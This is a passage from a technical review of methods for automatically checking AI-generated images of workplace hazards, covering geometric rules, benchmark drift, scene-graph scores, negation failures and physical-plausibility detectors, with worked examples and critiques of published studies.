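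Overlap between bounding boxes also doesn't show whether two objects are touching. A worker walking several metres in front of a shelf overlaps it in the image, while the boxes around a crate and the pallet it rests on may share only an edge.

Mun and colleagues use a more careful rule for "on". In each column of pixels, the program compares the lowest pixel of the upper object with the top edge of the lower one, and treats them as touching if they are within 2% of the image height. This works for a cup on a table seen from the side, but not for the strap on a floor seen from standing height, because the floor continues behind the strap and the program finds no top edge where the two meet. By this formula, the strap in the worked example scores about 0.5 for being on the floor, below the required 0.6, and a hovering strap that covered the same pixels would get the same score. They do let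 a VLM overrule repeated failures of this check.

Geometric measurements can also disagree with human ratings because they capture something slightly different. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), the instructions showed where in the image an object should go. A detector located the objects in 168 generated images, and a program calculated how much each object's box overlapped its target box. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.44. GPT-5, judging how well images followed visual instructions, reached 0.72, close to the 0.74 between people. The low correlation for overlap is probably due more to the choice of measurement than to measuring in general, because an object can be in the right place and still fill only half of its target box.

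### Benchmark drift

A fixed checker whose results match human judgments when it is new can become less accurate over time because the images that generators produce change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift.

An audit of GenEval used 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators, with three annotations per image. The table shows the scores on the original prompts.

| Generator | Released | GenEval score | Human score |
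|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 17.7 points below the human score, so it rejected at least about a fifth of the images that people considered correct. It also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked Gemini first. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, so errors of this size could easily hide a real improvement or show a false one.

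Kamath and colleagues blame the detector. COCO dates from 2014, and its toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or in people's hands. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's birds are often in the sky. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on examples like this one rather than a controlled test. Hazard images often show an ordinary object in an unusual place, so a detector that relies on context may be least reliable on them.

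*EPIC* provides some further evidence. The system it describes checks each generated image against a list of requirements, then edits or regenerates the image until it meets them all. GenEval marked 227 of the final images as failures. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recheck them, and it judged 190 (84%) correct, including 32 of the 36 position failures. They print twelve of the disputed images with GenEval's reasons. In seven, including both position examples, the detector had failed to find an object, so GenEval never applied its position rule.

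The audit covered only images that GenEval rejected, so the 84% isn't the share of good images that GenEval rejects. EPIC had also checked the images before GenEval scored them, which would make good images unusually common among the rejections. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, but it would have to be wrong about most of the 190 images for GenEval's rejections to look reliable.

### What a wrong rejection costs

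EPIC's own checks are strict too. Mun and colleagues compared 1,000 of the checks' verdicts with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given only the image and the requirement. When the checks passed a spatial relation, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed 94% of the time. But the checks passed only 58% of the spatial relations that GPT-5.6 Sol judged correct, and 37% of the actions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Mun and colleagues note that wrongly rejecting an image wastes computation, while wrongly accepting one ends the search too early. In a training set, a wrongly accepted image also adds a false label.

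Suppose a generator gets the strap right in 60% of images. The table compares two invented checkers.

| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Good images it accepts | 58% | 95% |
| Bad images it accepts | 5% | 30% |
| Images needed for 1,000 acceptances | About 2,720 | About 1,450 |
| Bad images among the 1,000 | About 54 | About 174 |

The strict checker needs about 1,270 more images. The generator in Mun and colleagues' main experiment took 4.3 seconds per image on one graphics card, so generating the extra images would take about an hour and a half. The extra time is well worth it to avoid 120 false labels.

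The calculation assumes that the strict checker rejects good images at random. In practice, as with required questions, it will reject images with hard-to-see straps more often than those with obvious ones, and more computing doesn't fix that. The balance also changes when the aim is to measure a generator's quality, because every wrong rejection then lowers its score.

### Marking the evidence before answering

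Grounding means tying an answer about an image to marked evidence in it. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, combine a VLM's flexibility with a fixed calculation. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, has 801 prompts, each with its own checking program written by Claude Opus 5. One prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The check runs in four steps:

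1. The VLM answers easy questions, such as whether the main objects are visible. If any answer is "no", the image scores zero.
2. For a hard question, the system draws evidence on the image, here a line extending the needle and an outline of the sun.
3. The VLM says whether the marks are in the right place. If they aren't, the system tries again, up to a limit.
4. An ordinary program calculates the answer from the marks. In this case, it tests whether the line meets the outline.

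The VLM gave the same answer as people on 80 of 117 hard questions (68.4%) when asked directly, and on 107 (91.5%) with marked evidence. The sample is small, but a gain of 27 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of VLM seems to matter little, since three VLMs agreed with each other on more than 96% of the study's questions.

The comparison doesn't test the checking programs. Hu, Bell and Zheng fed the human answers into the same programs, so a badly written rule would have affected the human and VLM results equally and gone unnoticed. If the strap rule used bounding boxes instead of a floor mask, the program could pass a strap lying beside the walkway even when people and the VLM agreed perfectly on where everything was.

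The method also needs many model reads, an average of 59.5 per image. Checking the 3,585 construction images that Kim and Yi made would take about 213,000 reads. A hazard with only two or three required facts should need fewer reads per image.

The table shows some of the strict scores, the percentage of scored prompts for which an image passed every hard question.

| Model | Overall | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
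|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 26.7 |

Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score of any image model working from the original prompts, and GPT-Image-2.5 had the best spatial score. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score but did not improve its strict spatial score, so more detailed wording may not be enough to get a strap drawn in the right place. GPT-6 Astra did better by writing a web page that draws the scene, though the pictures were less attractive.

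Hu, Bell and Zheng chose the prompts because they were hard. The spatial ones include drawing in three-point perspective and unfolding solid shapes, so a score of 18.4 doesn't mean that GPT-Image-2.5 would misplace the strap four times out of five.

The system withholds an image from scoring when it can't mark the evidence reliably, which happens when an object is too small, is close in colour to its background, or overlaps with others. Weaker generators had more images withheld, so their scores cover less of their output. Withholding these images is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a hazard set they would often include a thin grey strap on a grey floor, so a person should check them before anyone discards them.

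## Scene-graph checks built for hazard scenes

Every checker needs a description of a correct image, which the question-based and geometric methods take from the prompt. A hazard researcher can instead start from a scene graph and derive both the prompt and the checks from it. Acharjee and colleagues built such a system for workplace accidents and tested it on plastic packaging left on the floor, the hazard in the strap example.

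### From injury reports to assertions

The system starts with the 89,068 OSHA injury reports from January 2015 to January 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model prompted to act as a safety inspector, labeled the hazard in each report as an object plus a condition, such as "ladder placed on uneven surface". It classified 35,153 of the injuries (39%) as caused by a preventable hazard and 28,246, such as muscles strained while lifting, as having no avoidable outside cause. It classified the other 25,669 reports as having too little information. Acharjee and colleagues report no human check of this sorting.

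They then converted each preventable hazard into an embedding and clustered similar ones. After looking through the densest clusters, they chose six: walkway obstructions (197 descriptions), loose cables (120), unguarded floor openings (110), plastic packaging debris (97), scaffolds without guardrails (76) and wet floors (65). These 665 descriptions are less than 2% of the preventable hazards, so the six types, though clearly defined, cover very little of what injures people at work.

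For each hazard, Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, generated a workplace scene where it could occur and wrote the scene as a graph. A smaller Llama model condensed the graph into a short prompt for the image model. The graph also provided one assertion for each attribute ("The platform is metal") and one for each edge ("The hard hat is below the platform edge"). BLIP-2, a VLM from 2023, scored each assertion from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be true of the image.

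TIFA and the Davidsonian method derive a prompt's structure from its wording, whereas here the structure exists before the prompt. However, Llama made up most of that structure. The injury report mentions strapping on a floor, and Llama added the shelves and carts around it, so an image that shows the hazard perfectly can lose points for a missing cart. The short prompt may also omit details that the assertions still require.

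Some assertions can't be checked by looking at the image. In Acharjee and colleagues' graph for a wet floor, the spilled water has the attributes "clear" and "slippery". Slipperiness isn't visible, so BLIP-2 can only answer from what is usually true of spills.

### Weighting the hazard

The VQA Graph Score combines the assertion scores. Each node's score, S_v, is the average over the assertions about its attributes, and each edge's score, S_r, is the score of its single assertion. The total is a weighted average:

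$$S_{\text{graph}} = \frac{\sum_v w_v S_v + \sum_r w_r S_r}{\sum_v w_v + \sum_r w_r}$$

Most weights are 1, but the main hazard object gets a weight of λ and every edge touching it gets a weight of γ. Acharjee and colleagues require λ and γ to be above 1 but don't give the values they used.

Take the image with the strap coiled on a shelf, using the same invented probabilities as before. The strap node scores 0.965, the average of 0.98 for being there and 0.95 for being yellow. The walkway scores 0.97, the worker with the box 0.96, and the edge "strap lies across walkway" 0.20. Without extra weights, the score is

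$$\frac{0.965+0.97+0.96+0.20}{4} = 0.77$$

With λ and γ both set to 3, it is

$$\frac{3(0.965)+0.97+0.96+3(0.20)}{3+1+1+3} = 0.68$$

The extra weights lower the score by only 0.09, even though the image has no trip hazard. Tripling the edge's weight lowers the score, but tripling the strap's weight offsets part of that drop because the strap is drawn well. The table shows the two effects separately and adds the image of a grey strap lying across the walkway, which does show the hazard.

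| Extra weight | Strap coiled on a shelf | Grey strap across the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Strap and edge, both 3 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Edge only, 3 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Strap only, 3 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Even without extra weights, the graph score ranks the two images correctly, which a plain average over the five questions could not do. It averages the strap's attributes before combining them with the rest, so a wrong colour lowers the score less. But adding weight only to the strap reverses the order, and adding weight to both the strap and the edge gives a much smaller gap than adding it to the edge alone. If λ and γ are equal, the shelf image's score can't fall below 0.58, the average of the strap's score and the edge's, however large the weights become.

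The rule also gives the extra weight γ to edges that have nothing to do with the danger. In the wet-floor graph, an industrial cart is "parked near spill". That edge touches the hazard object, so it counts as much as one that places the spill in someone's path. Researchers using the score should give the extra weight only to the hazard-defining relation, or make it a requirement.

### Scores for four image models

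Acharjee and colleagues tested four image models on the plastic debris prompts.

| Image model | Parameters | CLIP score | BLIP matching | VQA Graph Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| NVIDIA Cosmos | 14 billion | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| HiDream-I1 | 17 billion | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The CLIP scores are raw cosine similarities, and all four are about what a well-matched photograph and caption would get. The graph scores differ much more, and they agree with what Acharjee and colleagues saw in the images. HiDream tended to blend the debris into the floor naturally, while Stable Diffusion often failed to show the hazard clearly or seemed to paste it on top of the scene.

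The graph scores rise with model size, which Acharjee and colleagues take as a sign that larger models compose scenes better. However, four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. Size is also a poor guide to correctness. In the human audit of GenEval, annotators accepted more images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large than from FLUX.1-dev, which is 50% larger.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Acharjee and colleagues' example of a clear hazard, an image of a plastic bag in a walkway, scores 0.46. An image of loosely wound plastic wrap, where the danger is ambiguous, scores 0.27. They propose using the score to decide which images to discard and regenerate, but don't give a passing score.

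### Why entropy does not validate the score

Acharjee and colleagues evaluated the graph score using mismatched pairs and entropy. Nobody labelled the images as right or wrong, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the score is correct.

They scored each prompt against a mismatched image, taken either from Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, or from the generated images. The graph scores fell in both cases, while the CLIP scores overlapped heavily with those of the correct pairs. This shows that the graph score depends on what is in the image. But a mismatched image differs from the correct one in many ways, including the room, the background objects and the kind of plastic. The score could respond to all of those differences and still miss a strap that has moved from the floor to a shelf.

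Entropy describes how widely a set of scores is spread. If a program sorts the scores into bins and p_i is the share that falls into bin i, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Acharjee and colleagues treat high entropy as evidence that a score is informative. On correct pairs, the graph score's entropy averaged 0.24 bits higher than CLIP's and 2.32 bits higher than BLIP's.

Scores can be widely spread and still be wrong. Random numbers spread evenly across 16 bins have an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum. A perfect checker that gives 1 to every correct image and 0 to every incorrect one has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so ranking by entropy would place random numbers above it.

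The study's own figures show the same problem.

| Pairs | BLIP | CLIP | VQA Graph Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs, four models | 1.14–1.99 | 3.41–3.60 | 3.58–3.98 |
| Prompts with shuffled generated images | 2.90 | 3.98 | 4.11 |
| Prompts with Flickr30k photographs | 0.02 | 3.71 | 3.64 |

The graph score's entropy is highest when prompts and images are mismatched. BLIP has the lowest entropy in the table, 0.02 bits, because it correctly scored nearly every unrelated photograph close to zero.

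Calculating AUROC on the same pairs would have been a better test because it would show how often a correct pair outscores a shuffled one, though it still wouldn't measure sensitivity to a single misplaced strap. The study does show that, for one type of hazard, the graph score can separate image models that CLIP and BLIP rate almost equally. It gives no evidence that an individual image scoring 0.50 is more accurate than one scoring 0.40.

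### Scene graphs as instructions for the image model

The best evidence for scene graphs concerns their use in generation. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5 turn written laboratory scenarios into graphs and gave these to Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model. On the same 20 hazardous scenarios, captions produced 7 acceptable images and graphs produced 17, or 85%. With so few scenarios, the true rate for graphs could be from about 62% to 97%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. Part of it may come from the accompanying instructions to treat the graph as authoritative and to show the hazard through natural visual cues.

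Chakraborty and colleagues describe errors in images generated from captions. The image model put gloves on a contaminated bench when the caption placed them on a clean surface. For a scene of liquid nitrogen boiling off a warm surface, it drew the container but left out the vapour. It drew a container labelled for laundry as a generic container. The scene graph represents each of these facts, such as the liquid nitrogen turning into gas, as a separate node or edge, which makes them harder to lose than in a long sentence.

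Before any images were generated, two human annotators reviewed the graph and the list of hazards for each of 404 scenarios and agreed completely. Chakraborty and colleagues dropped ten scenarios that a single picture can't show and generated five images for each of the remaining 394, or 1,970 in all.

They then compared two VLMs with human annotators on one image per scenario to choose one for filtering the images. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of these 394 images and GPT-5.2 Pro on 21.3%. They chose Gemini, which accepted 1,207 of the 1,970 images.

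An agreement rate of 63.2% means that Gemini's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 145 images. In 125 of these, Gemini rejected an image that the annotators considered correct, so it wrongly accepted only about 20. If it accepted the same share of this sample as of the full set, the annotators must have approved about 88% of the sample. Filtering would then have reduced the share of bad images from roughly 12% to 8%, while discarding more than a third of the good ones. These rough estimates suggest that most of the images' accuracy came from the scene graphs and that the filter added little.

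The filter also made the dataset easier. Chakraborty and colleagues found that Gemini often missed fine detail, such as a tear in a glove. They tested Gemma 4-2B, a small VLM, on the 125 good images that Gemini had rejected. It recognised 19% of the hazardous images in that set, compared with 27% of those in the test images that had passed the filter.

### Auditing whether an action would cause harm

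An assertion such as "the strap lies across the walkway" checks the arrangement of objects but not the danger it creates. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks the danger directly. Its images are meant to train a model that warns household robots about unsafe tasks. Each scene comes with an ordinary instruction, such as heating food in the microwave, which is hazardous because of something in the picture, such as a metal bowl inside the microwave.

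They edit photographs of real homes, because fully generated rooms often have distorted proportions or unrealistic layouts. The process has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at a photograph and writes an instruction, one edit that makes it dangerous to follow and another that keeps it safe. The dangerous edit has to break one of 33 safety principles.
2. An image editor makes the changes.
3. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large VLM, looks for visual faults, including floating objects, distorted shapes, wrong sizes and things that don't belong in the room.
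4. The same VLM audits the hazard. It receives the image, the instruction, the stated hazard and boxes around the relevant objects. It checks that each box contains the right object, then decides whether following the instruction in this scene would really create the stated hazard.

If the answer is no, the auditor rejects the image and proposes an edit, such as moving a cloth closer to a flame. A second image editor then retries the failed cases. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they include the auditor's proposal in that editor's instructions, although it would fit there.

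This audit works well for the strap scene. If the instruction is "carry the box to the end of the walkway" and the stated hazard is "the worker trips over the strap", a strap on a shelf fails because nobody would trip over it. A strap behind a closed barrier also fails for that reason, even though every assertion about the strap is true. A grey strap passes because the worker could still trip over it.

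The process produced 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes. Human reviewers verified a separate benchmark of 512 unsafe and 272 safe images. Lu and colleagues don't report how many images the reviewers rejected, which would have shown how reliable the audit is.

For the benchmark, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-235B whether the instruction was safe in each of these scenes, without telling it what the hazard was. It flagged 77% of the unsafe scenes but described the correct hazard in only 45%. It also called 35% of the safe scenes unsafe, although the same model had checked safe scenes for leftover risks during filtering. Its verdict evidently depends a good deal on the question. An auditor given the intended hazard has an easier task, but it may also be biased toward reporting that hazard.

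### When the graph itself cancels the hazard

The "wet floor" signs that Llama sometimes added without being asked cause more trouble in a scene-graph system than elsewhere, because the graph supplies both the image prompt and the assertions used to score the image. The image model draws the sign, BLIP-2 confirms it, and the score rises, while an image that correctly leaves the sign out loses points. The score measures agreement with the graph, so it can't detect an error in the graph itself. Someone has to check the graph before generation, as Chakraborty and colleagues' annotators did.

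Marking an object as absent in the graph doesn't solve the problem either. Acharjee and colleagues' wet-floor graph contains a warning sign marked "not deployed". If the prompt includes that phrase, the generated image may well show a sign.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares images from paired prompts, such as one with an ambulance on a rural road and one stating that there is no ambulance there. In a human study of two image models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, annotators still saw the negated object, attribute or relation in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the failure is clearly common.

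Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they tested eleven image models in *NegT2IBench*. The models got the colour right in 85% of images when a prompt asked for something like "a red cup", but in only 31% when it asked for "a non-red cup". For 41.5% of the statements that the images failed to satisfy, the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

It is therefore safer to leave the unwanted object out of the prompt and describe what should be visible instead, such as "a puddle on a bare concrete floor". Lu and colleagues do the opposite and give their image editor a long list of forbidden signs, posters and sticky notes. They don't report how often signs appeared anyway, and neither of their filters checks specifically for signs. The image still needs a check even when the prompt leaves the object out, since an image model may add a guardrail to a roof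 because roofs often have one.

### Writing assertions about what must be absent

As with the earlier question about the barrier, it is best to ask whether the unwanted thing is present and require a "no", rather than negate the question. Elfatairy and colleagues tested both forms on 600 images, each labelled by three people. Eight VQA models answered questions about forbidden attributes and relations, such as "Is the bench wooden?" (correct answer "no") and "Is the bench non-wooden?" (correct answer "yes"). The study measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Negated wording lowered agreement for all eight models, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of them, fell from 74.3 to 66.5.

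*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that models often performed at chance level on its NegBench test. *NegVQA* (2025) reports that every model it tested struggled with negated questions. According to *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026), a VLM that fails to understand a negation tends to answer as if it weren't there. Such a model would treat "Is the walkway free of barriers?" as asking whether barriers are present, so the checker would accept images with barriers and reject images without them.

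In a scene-graph system, the assertion should therefore be "a barrier closes off the walkway", and its score should be one minus BLIP-2's confidence. The table gives examples for three hazards.

| Hazard | Require "yes" | Require "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Strap across a walkway | Does the strap lie across the walkway? | Does a barrier close off the walkway? |
| Spill on a floor | Is there liquid where people walk? | Is a warning sign standing beside the liquid? |
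| Open roof edge | Is a worker standing near the roof edge? | Is there a guardrail along the edge? |

The questions that require a "yes" have to come first. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that an image with no bench satisfies "a non-wooden bench". Similarly, a picture of an empty office would pass if the only question were whether a guardrail is absent from a roof edge.

The wording should also describe the thing that removes the danger. "Is there a sign?" would reject good hazard images that show signs on the warehouse walls or a folded warning sign in a corner, even though these don't make a spill safe. A project that can accept losing some images could use the broader question to select images for a person to review.

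Averaging hides a failed absence just as it hides a missing relation. Suppose an image shows the strap correctly but also has a closed barrier, which the VLM detects with a probability of 0.93. The four original parts of the graph average 0.96. Adding the absence assertion, which scores 0.07, brings the average down only to 0.78, slightly above the 0.77 of the strap on the shelf. The absence has to be one of the required conditions:

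$$\min\big(p_{\text{strap}},\; p_{\text{walkway}},\; p_{\text{across}},\; 1-p_{\text{barrier}}\big) \ge t$$

CLIP similarity scores barely distinguish between images made from the positive prompts and images made from the negated ones. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, the average score was lower for the negated prompts by between 0.09 and 0.16 with a VQA model, but by at most 0.004 with CLIP.

A "no" can also mean that the checker failed to detect something. Elfatairy and colleagues used object detectors and geometric rules for their main results, and counted a forbidden relation as absent whenever the rules couldn't find it. Of the forbidden relations that passed, 19% passed only because the measurements were too ambiguous to establish any relation. For "in front of" and "behind", the figure was 55.5%. The checker could miss a thin chain across a walkway in the same way. A researcher can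 measure how often this happens by generating images with a chain or barrier, confirming by eye that it is there, and counting how many the checker still passes.

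## Checking whether the scene is physically possible

Prompts omit most physical requirements, so a checker that takes its requirements from the prompt doesn't check them, however well it interprets the image. For example, "A worker on a ladder reaches for a box" doesn't mention that the ladder's feet touch the floor.

The newest prompt-alignment scores have the same limit. *VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) describes a score that splits the text into small claims, finds the part of the image relevant to each one, estimates how well the image supports it, and averages the results. Across eight benchmarks, it averages 11.7 points more than VQAScore. But every claim comes from the text, so an image of a ladder whose feet hang in the air can get full marks. Adding "the ladder's feet touch the floor" to the text would help only a little, because that claim would be averaged with all the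 others.

### Seven kinds of physical error

No single check covers every physical error, so it helps to sort them by the evidence that would reveal them.

| Kind of error | Example in a hazard image | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Support and balance | A ladder leans on nothing | A gap where the object should touch its support |
| Contact and merging | The strap runs into the worker's boot | No outline between two solid bodies |
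| Relative size | A forklift reaches only to a worker's knee | Heights compared after allowing for distance |
| Grip and tool use | A drill sticks to the back of a hand | The position of the fingers around the handle |
| Human anatomy | A third arm steadies the ladder | A count of limbs and fingers, and the bend of the joints |
| Shadows, reflections and perspective | A shelf's shadow points towards the only lamp | Straight lines drawn through the image |
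| The working of machines | A saw's guard covers the motor and leaves the blade bare | Knowledge of how the machine is built |

Errors in how the generator draws machines are the hardest to tell apart from hazards. If a saw has no guard, the prompt may have asked for that violation, or the generator may have left the guard out by mistake.

### Asking a vision-language model

The simplest check is to give a VLM the image and a list of physics questions that is the same for every prompt, such as whether any two solid objects merge, whether everything that should be resting on something touches it, and whether anyone has too many arms. The VLM answers each question with "yes" or "no", or with a probability. The check is useful only if the VLM detects real faults without reporting many false ones.

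Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SalArt-VQA*. They collected 475 generated images with one obvious defect each, such as an extra finger or two merged body parts, and 356 real photographs of similar scenes. They asked 20 VLMs whether each image contained a visible defect. The table shows the results for six of the VLMs, alongside the average for three people.

| | Defects noticed | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
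|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 0% |

Sixteen of the 20 models detected fewer than half of the defects, although the defects were chosen for being easy to see. Newer models may do better, but results vary so widely between models that any VLM needs to be tested on this task before it is used.

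Suppose 100 out of 1,000 hazard images have an obvious defect. At these rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept about 450 images, perhaps one of them defective. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would accept about 860, including 17 defective ones. GPT-5.4 would accept 995, including 95 defective ones, so running it would be almost pointless. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarms seem tolerable because new images are easy to generate, but they would be a problem if they fell mainly on unusual scenes, since hazards are unusual scenes.

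A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues followed up with three multiple-choice questions about which object was faulty, where it was and what was wrong with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the verdict and all three answers right on only 53% of the defective images. Its verdict may be good enough for discarding images, but software that relied on its answers to repaint the faulty region would often repaint the wrong one.

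False alarms may be more common on generated images than on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues made 119 of their defective images by repainting a small region of a generated picture, and also tested the models on the untouched originals. For these originals, the right answer to every follow-up question was "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 chose that answer for all three questions on 96% of the real photographs but on only 1% of the untouched generated pictures. The untouched pictures may have had other small faults, but people rejected the suggested defects 99% of the time.

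Asking a VLM narrower questions helps. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checker for each kind of error. To check for missing feet, the system uses an object detector to find each person and crops the image around them. A VLM then looks at the crop and the full image and answers only whether a foot is missing, with ten labelled examples in its instructions. The image fails if any checker flags any crop.

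With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 8% higher than the best specially trained detector on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. It used a tenth of the labelled images, and its performance fell by about 9% when it had only 200. That is encouraging for hazard researchers, who could label 200 images in a day or two, but the main tests covered only human anatomy.

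As with required questions, false alarms add up when a single flag can reject an image. About two thirds of the images in the five test sets contained an error, so false alarms count for less in the reported scores than they would in a project with a good generator.

Burgess and colleagues also found that VLMs tend to answer "no artifact", and that instructing them to flag doubtful cases improved the results. *PhyDetEx* (2025) found that VLMs also tend to assume a generated video is plausible, and in *TRAVL* (2025) the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 41% on implausible clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the opposite bias on still images, so an instruction that corrects one model could make another worse.

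### Training on marked or rendered faults

Another approach is to train a model to produce a heat map of likely faults in an image. RichHF-18K, an early large dataset for this purpose, has about 18,000 generated images on which people marked the implausible areas.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models that mark suspicious regions of an image. They took each model's answer to be whichever of four boxes it marked most strongly. The best model, LEGION, picked the right box on fewer than half of the defective images, and the other two did little better than guessing. The test can't measure false alarms, because the models had no way to answer that nothing was wrong. The same problem arises in practice, because every heat map has a brightest spot, and someone has to decide how bright it must be to count as a fault.

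Human marks are slow to collect. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) instead used 3D graphics software to render 500 simple scenes of balls, boxes and cylinders. They rendered each scene once correctly and ten more times, each with a different fault, such as a floating object, a missing reflection or a missing contact shadow (the dark line where an object meets the floor).

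Before training on these images, the VLM LLaVA-1.5 flagged 97% of the faulty ones, but also 98% of the correct ones. After training, it flagged 99.6% of the faulty images and 14% of the correct ones. In an earlier pilot, it correctly named 99% of the floating objects and 98% of the missing contact shadows, the two faults that matter most for a hovering strap.

These figures depend heavily on how the software made the faults. It can misdirect a shadow by moving the lamp, or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. Esfahani and colleagues reserved one such method for each kind of fault for testing only, and LLaVA-1.5's score for naming the right fault then fell from 64% to 41%. The model had evidently learned, in part, to recognise traces of the construction method, such as a faint halo where a contact shadow used to be. An image generator that draws a hovering strap leaves different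 traces, so the 99% for floating objects is a poor guide to how often the model would catch that error.

### Combining fixed rules with a language model

Gupta, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Context Based Benchmarking Metrics for Multimodal Synthetic Images*, propose a score for aircraft and cars that looks at their parts. It has four steps:

1. A detector finds the parts, such as engines and wings or wheels and doors. Two VLMs also describe the parts, and a program combines the three counts.
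2. The program applies fixed rules about which parts must be present, where they must be and which parts need each other. For example, an aircraft with engines must have wings.
3. A language model reads the caption and a written summary of the parts, then gives a score from 0 to 100. It should notice that a DC-10 has four engines when it ought to have three.
4. The program combines the two scores and passes or fails the image.

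If each s is the share of rules satisfied, the rule score is

$$S_{\text{rules}} = 100\,(0.35\,s_{\text{presence}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{dependence}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{caption}})$$

The description of the final step gives the language model's score a weight of 0.6 and the rules 0.4 in one place, but reverses the weights in another. An image that gets 30 from the language model and 95 from the rules would total 56 with the first weights and 69 with the second, so it would fail or pass the mark of 60 depending on which are used. Each score must also meet a separate minimum, given once as 40 and once as 50, and either value would reject this image. That minimum is the best part of the design, because it stops good structure from making up for an impossible detail.

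The evidence for the score is thin. Gupta and colleagues ran it on 70 generated aircraft and 70 generated cars, but they report the spread of the scores, which is as poor a measure of accuracy here as entropy was for the VQA Graph Score. Experts labeled another 100 images. On those, 89% of the score's positive verdicts were correct, and it found 85% of the positives. But Gupta and colleagues chose the pass marks using the same images, so the score would probably do worse on new ones.

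They also print eight examples, one of which shows a car without wheels or bumpers, lifted off the ground. It gets a low score of 46, but VQAScore gives it 0.78, higher than the 0.28 for a physically sound BMW. The low score may reflect only the missing parts, because none of the rules tests whether a car touches the ground. The nearest one requires the centre of each wheel to be in the bottom 40% of the picture, so a complete car hovering just above the road could pass.

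The same rules would penalise an accurate image of a real accident. An overturned car has its wheels in the air and its roof on the road, so it breaks both the rule about wheels and the rule that the roof must be in the top 40% of the picture.

Training the detector takes about 700 annotated images for each new subject. For workplace hazards, these can be ordinary photographs, which are easy to find, because the detector only has to recognise ladders, straps and guards.

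### Shadows and vanishing points

A program can detect some physical errors by drawing straight lines through the image. If one small lamp lights the scene, a line from any point's shadow through the point itself leads to the lamp. In the image, all these lines must therefore meet at one spot, which may lie outside the frame.

In an invented example, with y growing downwards as before, the top of a post is at (400, 200) and its shadow at (350, 400), while the corner of a crate is at (600, 200) and its shadow at (650, 400). The lines joining each point to its shadow meet at the lamp's position, (500, −200), which is above the top edge of the picture. The shadow of a third point at (700, 300) must lie on the line from the lamp through that point, for instance at (780, 500). A shadow at (620, 500) would be inconsistent with the other two.

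Parallel edges allow a similar check because they appear to converge on a vanishing point in a photograph. The edges of the walkway in the earlier worked example meet at (500, 400), so the edges of a shelf parallel to the walkway should point there too. A shelf edge from (900, 700) to (700, 600), if extended, would pass 100 pixels below that point, so either the shelf stands at an angle to the walkway or the perspective is wrong.

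The vanishing point also gives the height of the horizon, which makes it possible to check relative size. If the camera is level and the floor is flat, the height H of someone standing on the floor, compared with the camera's height, is

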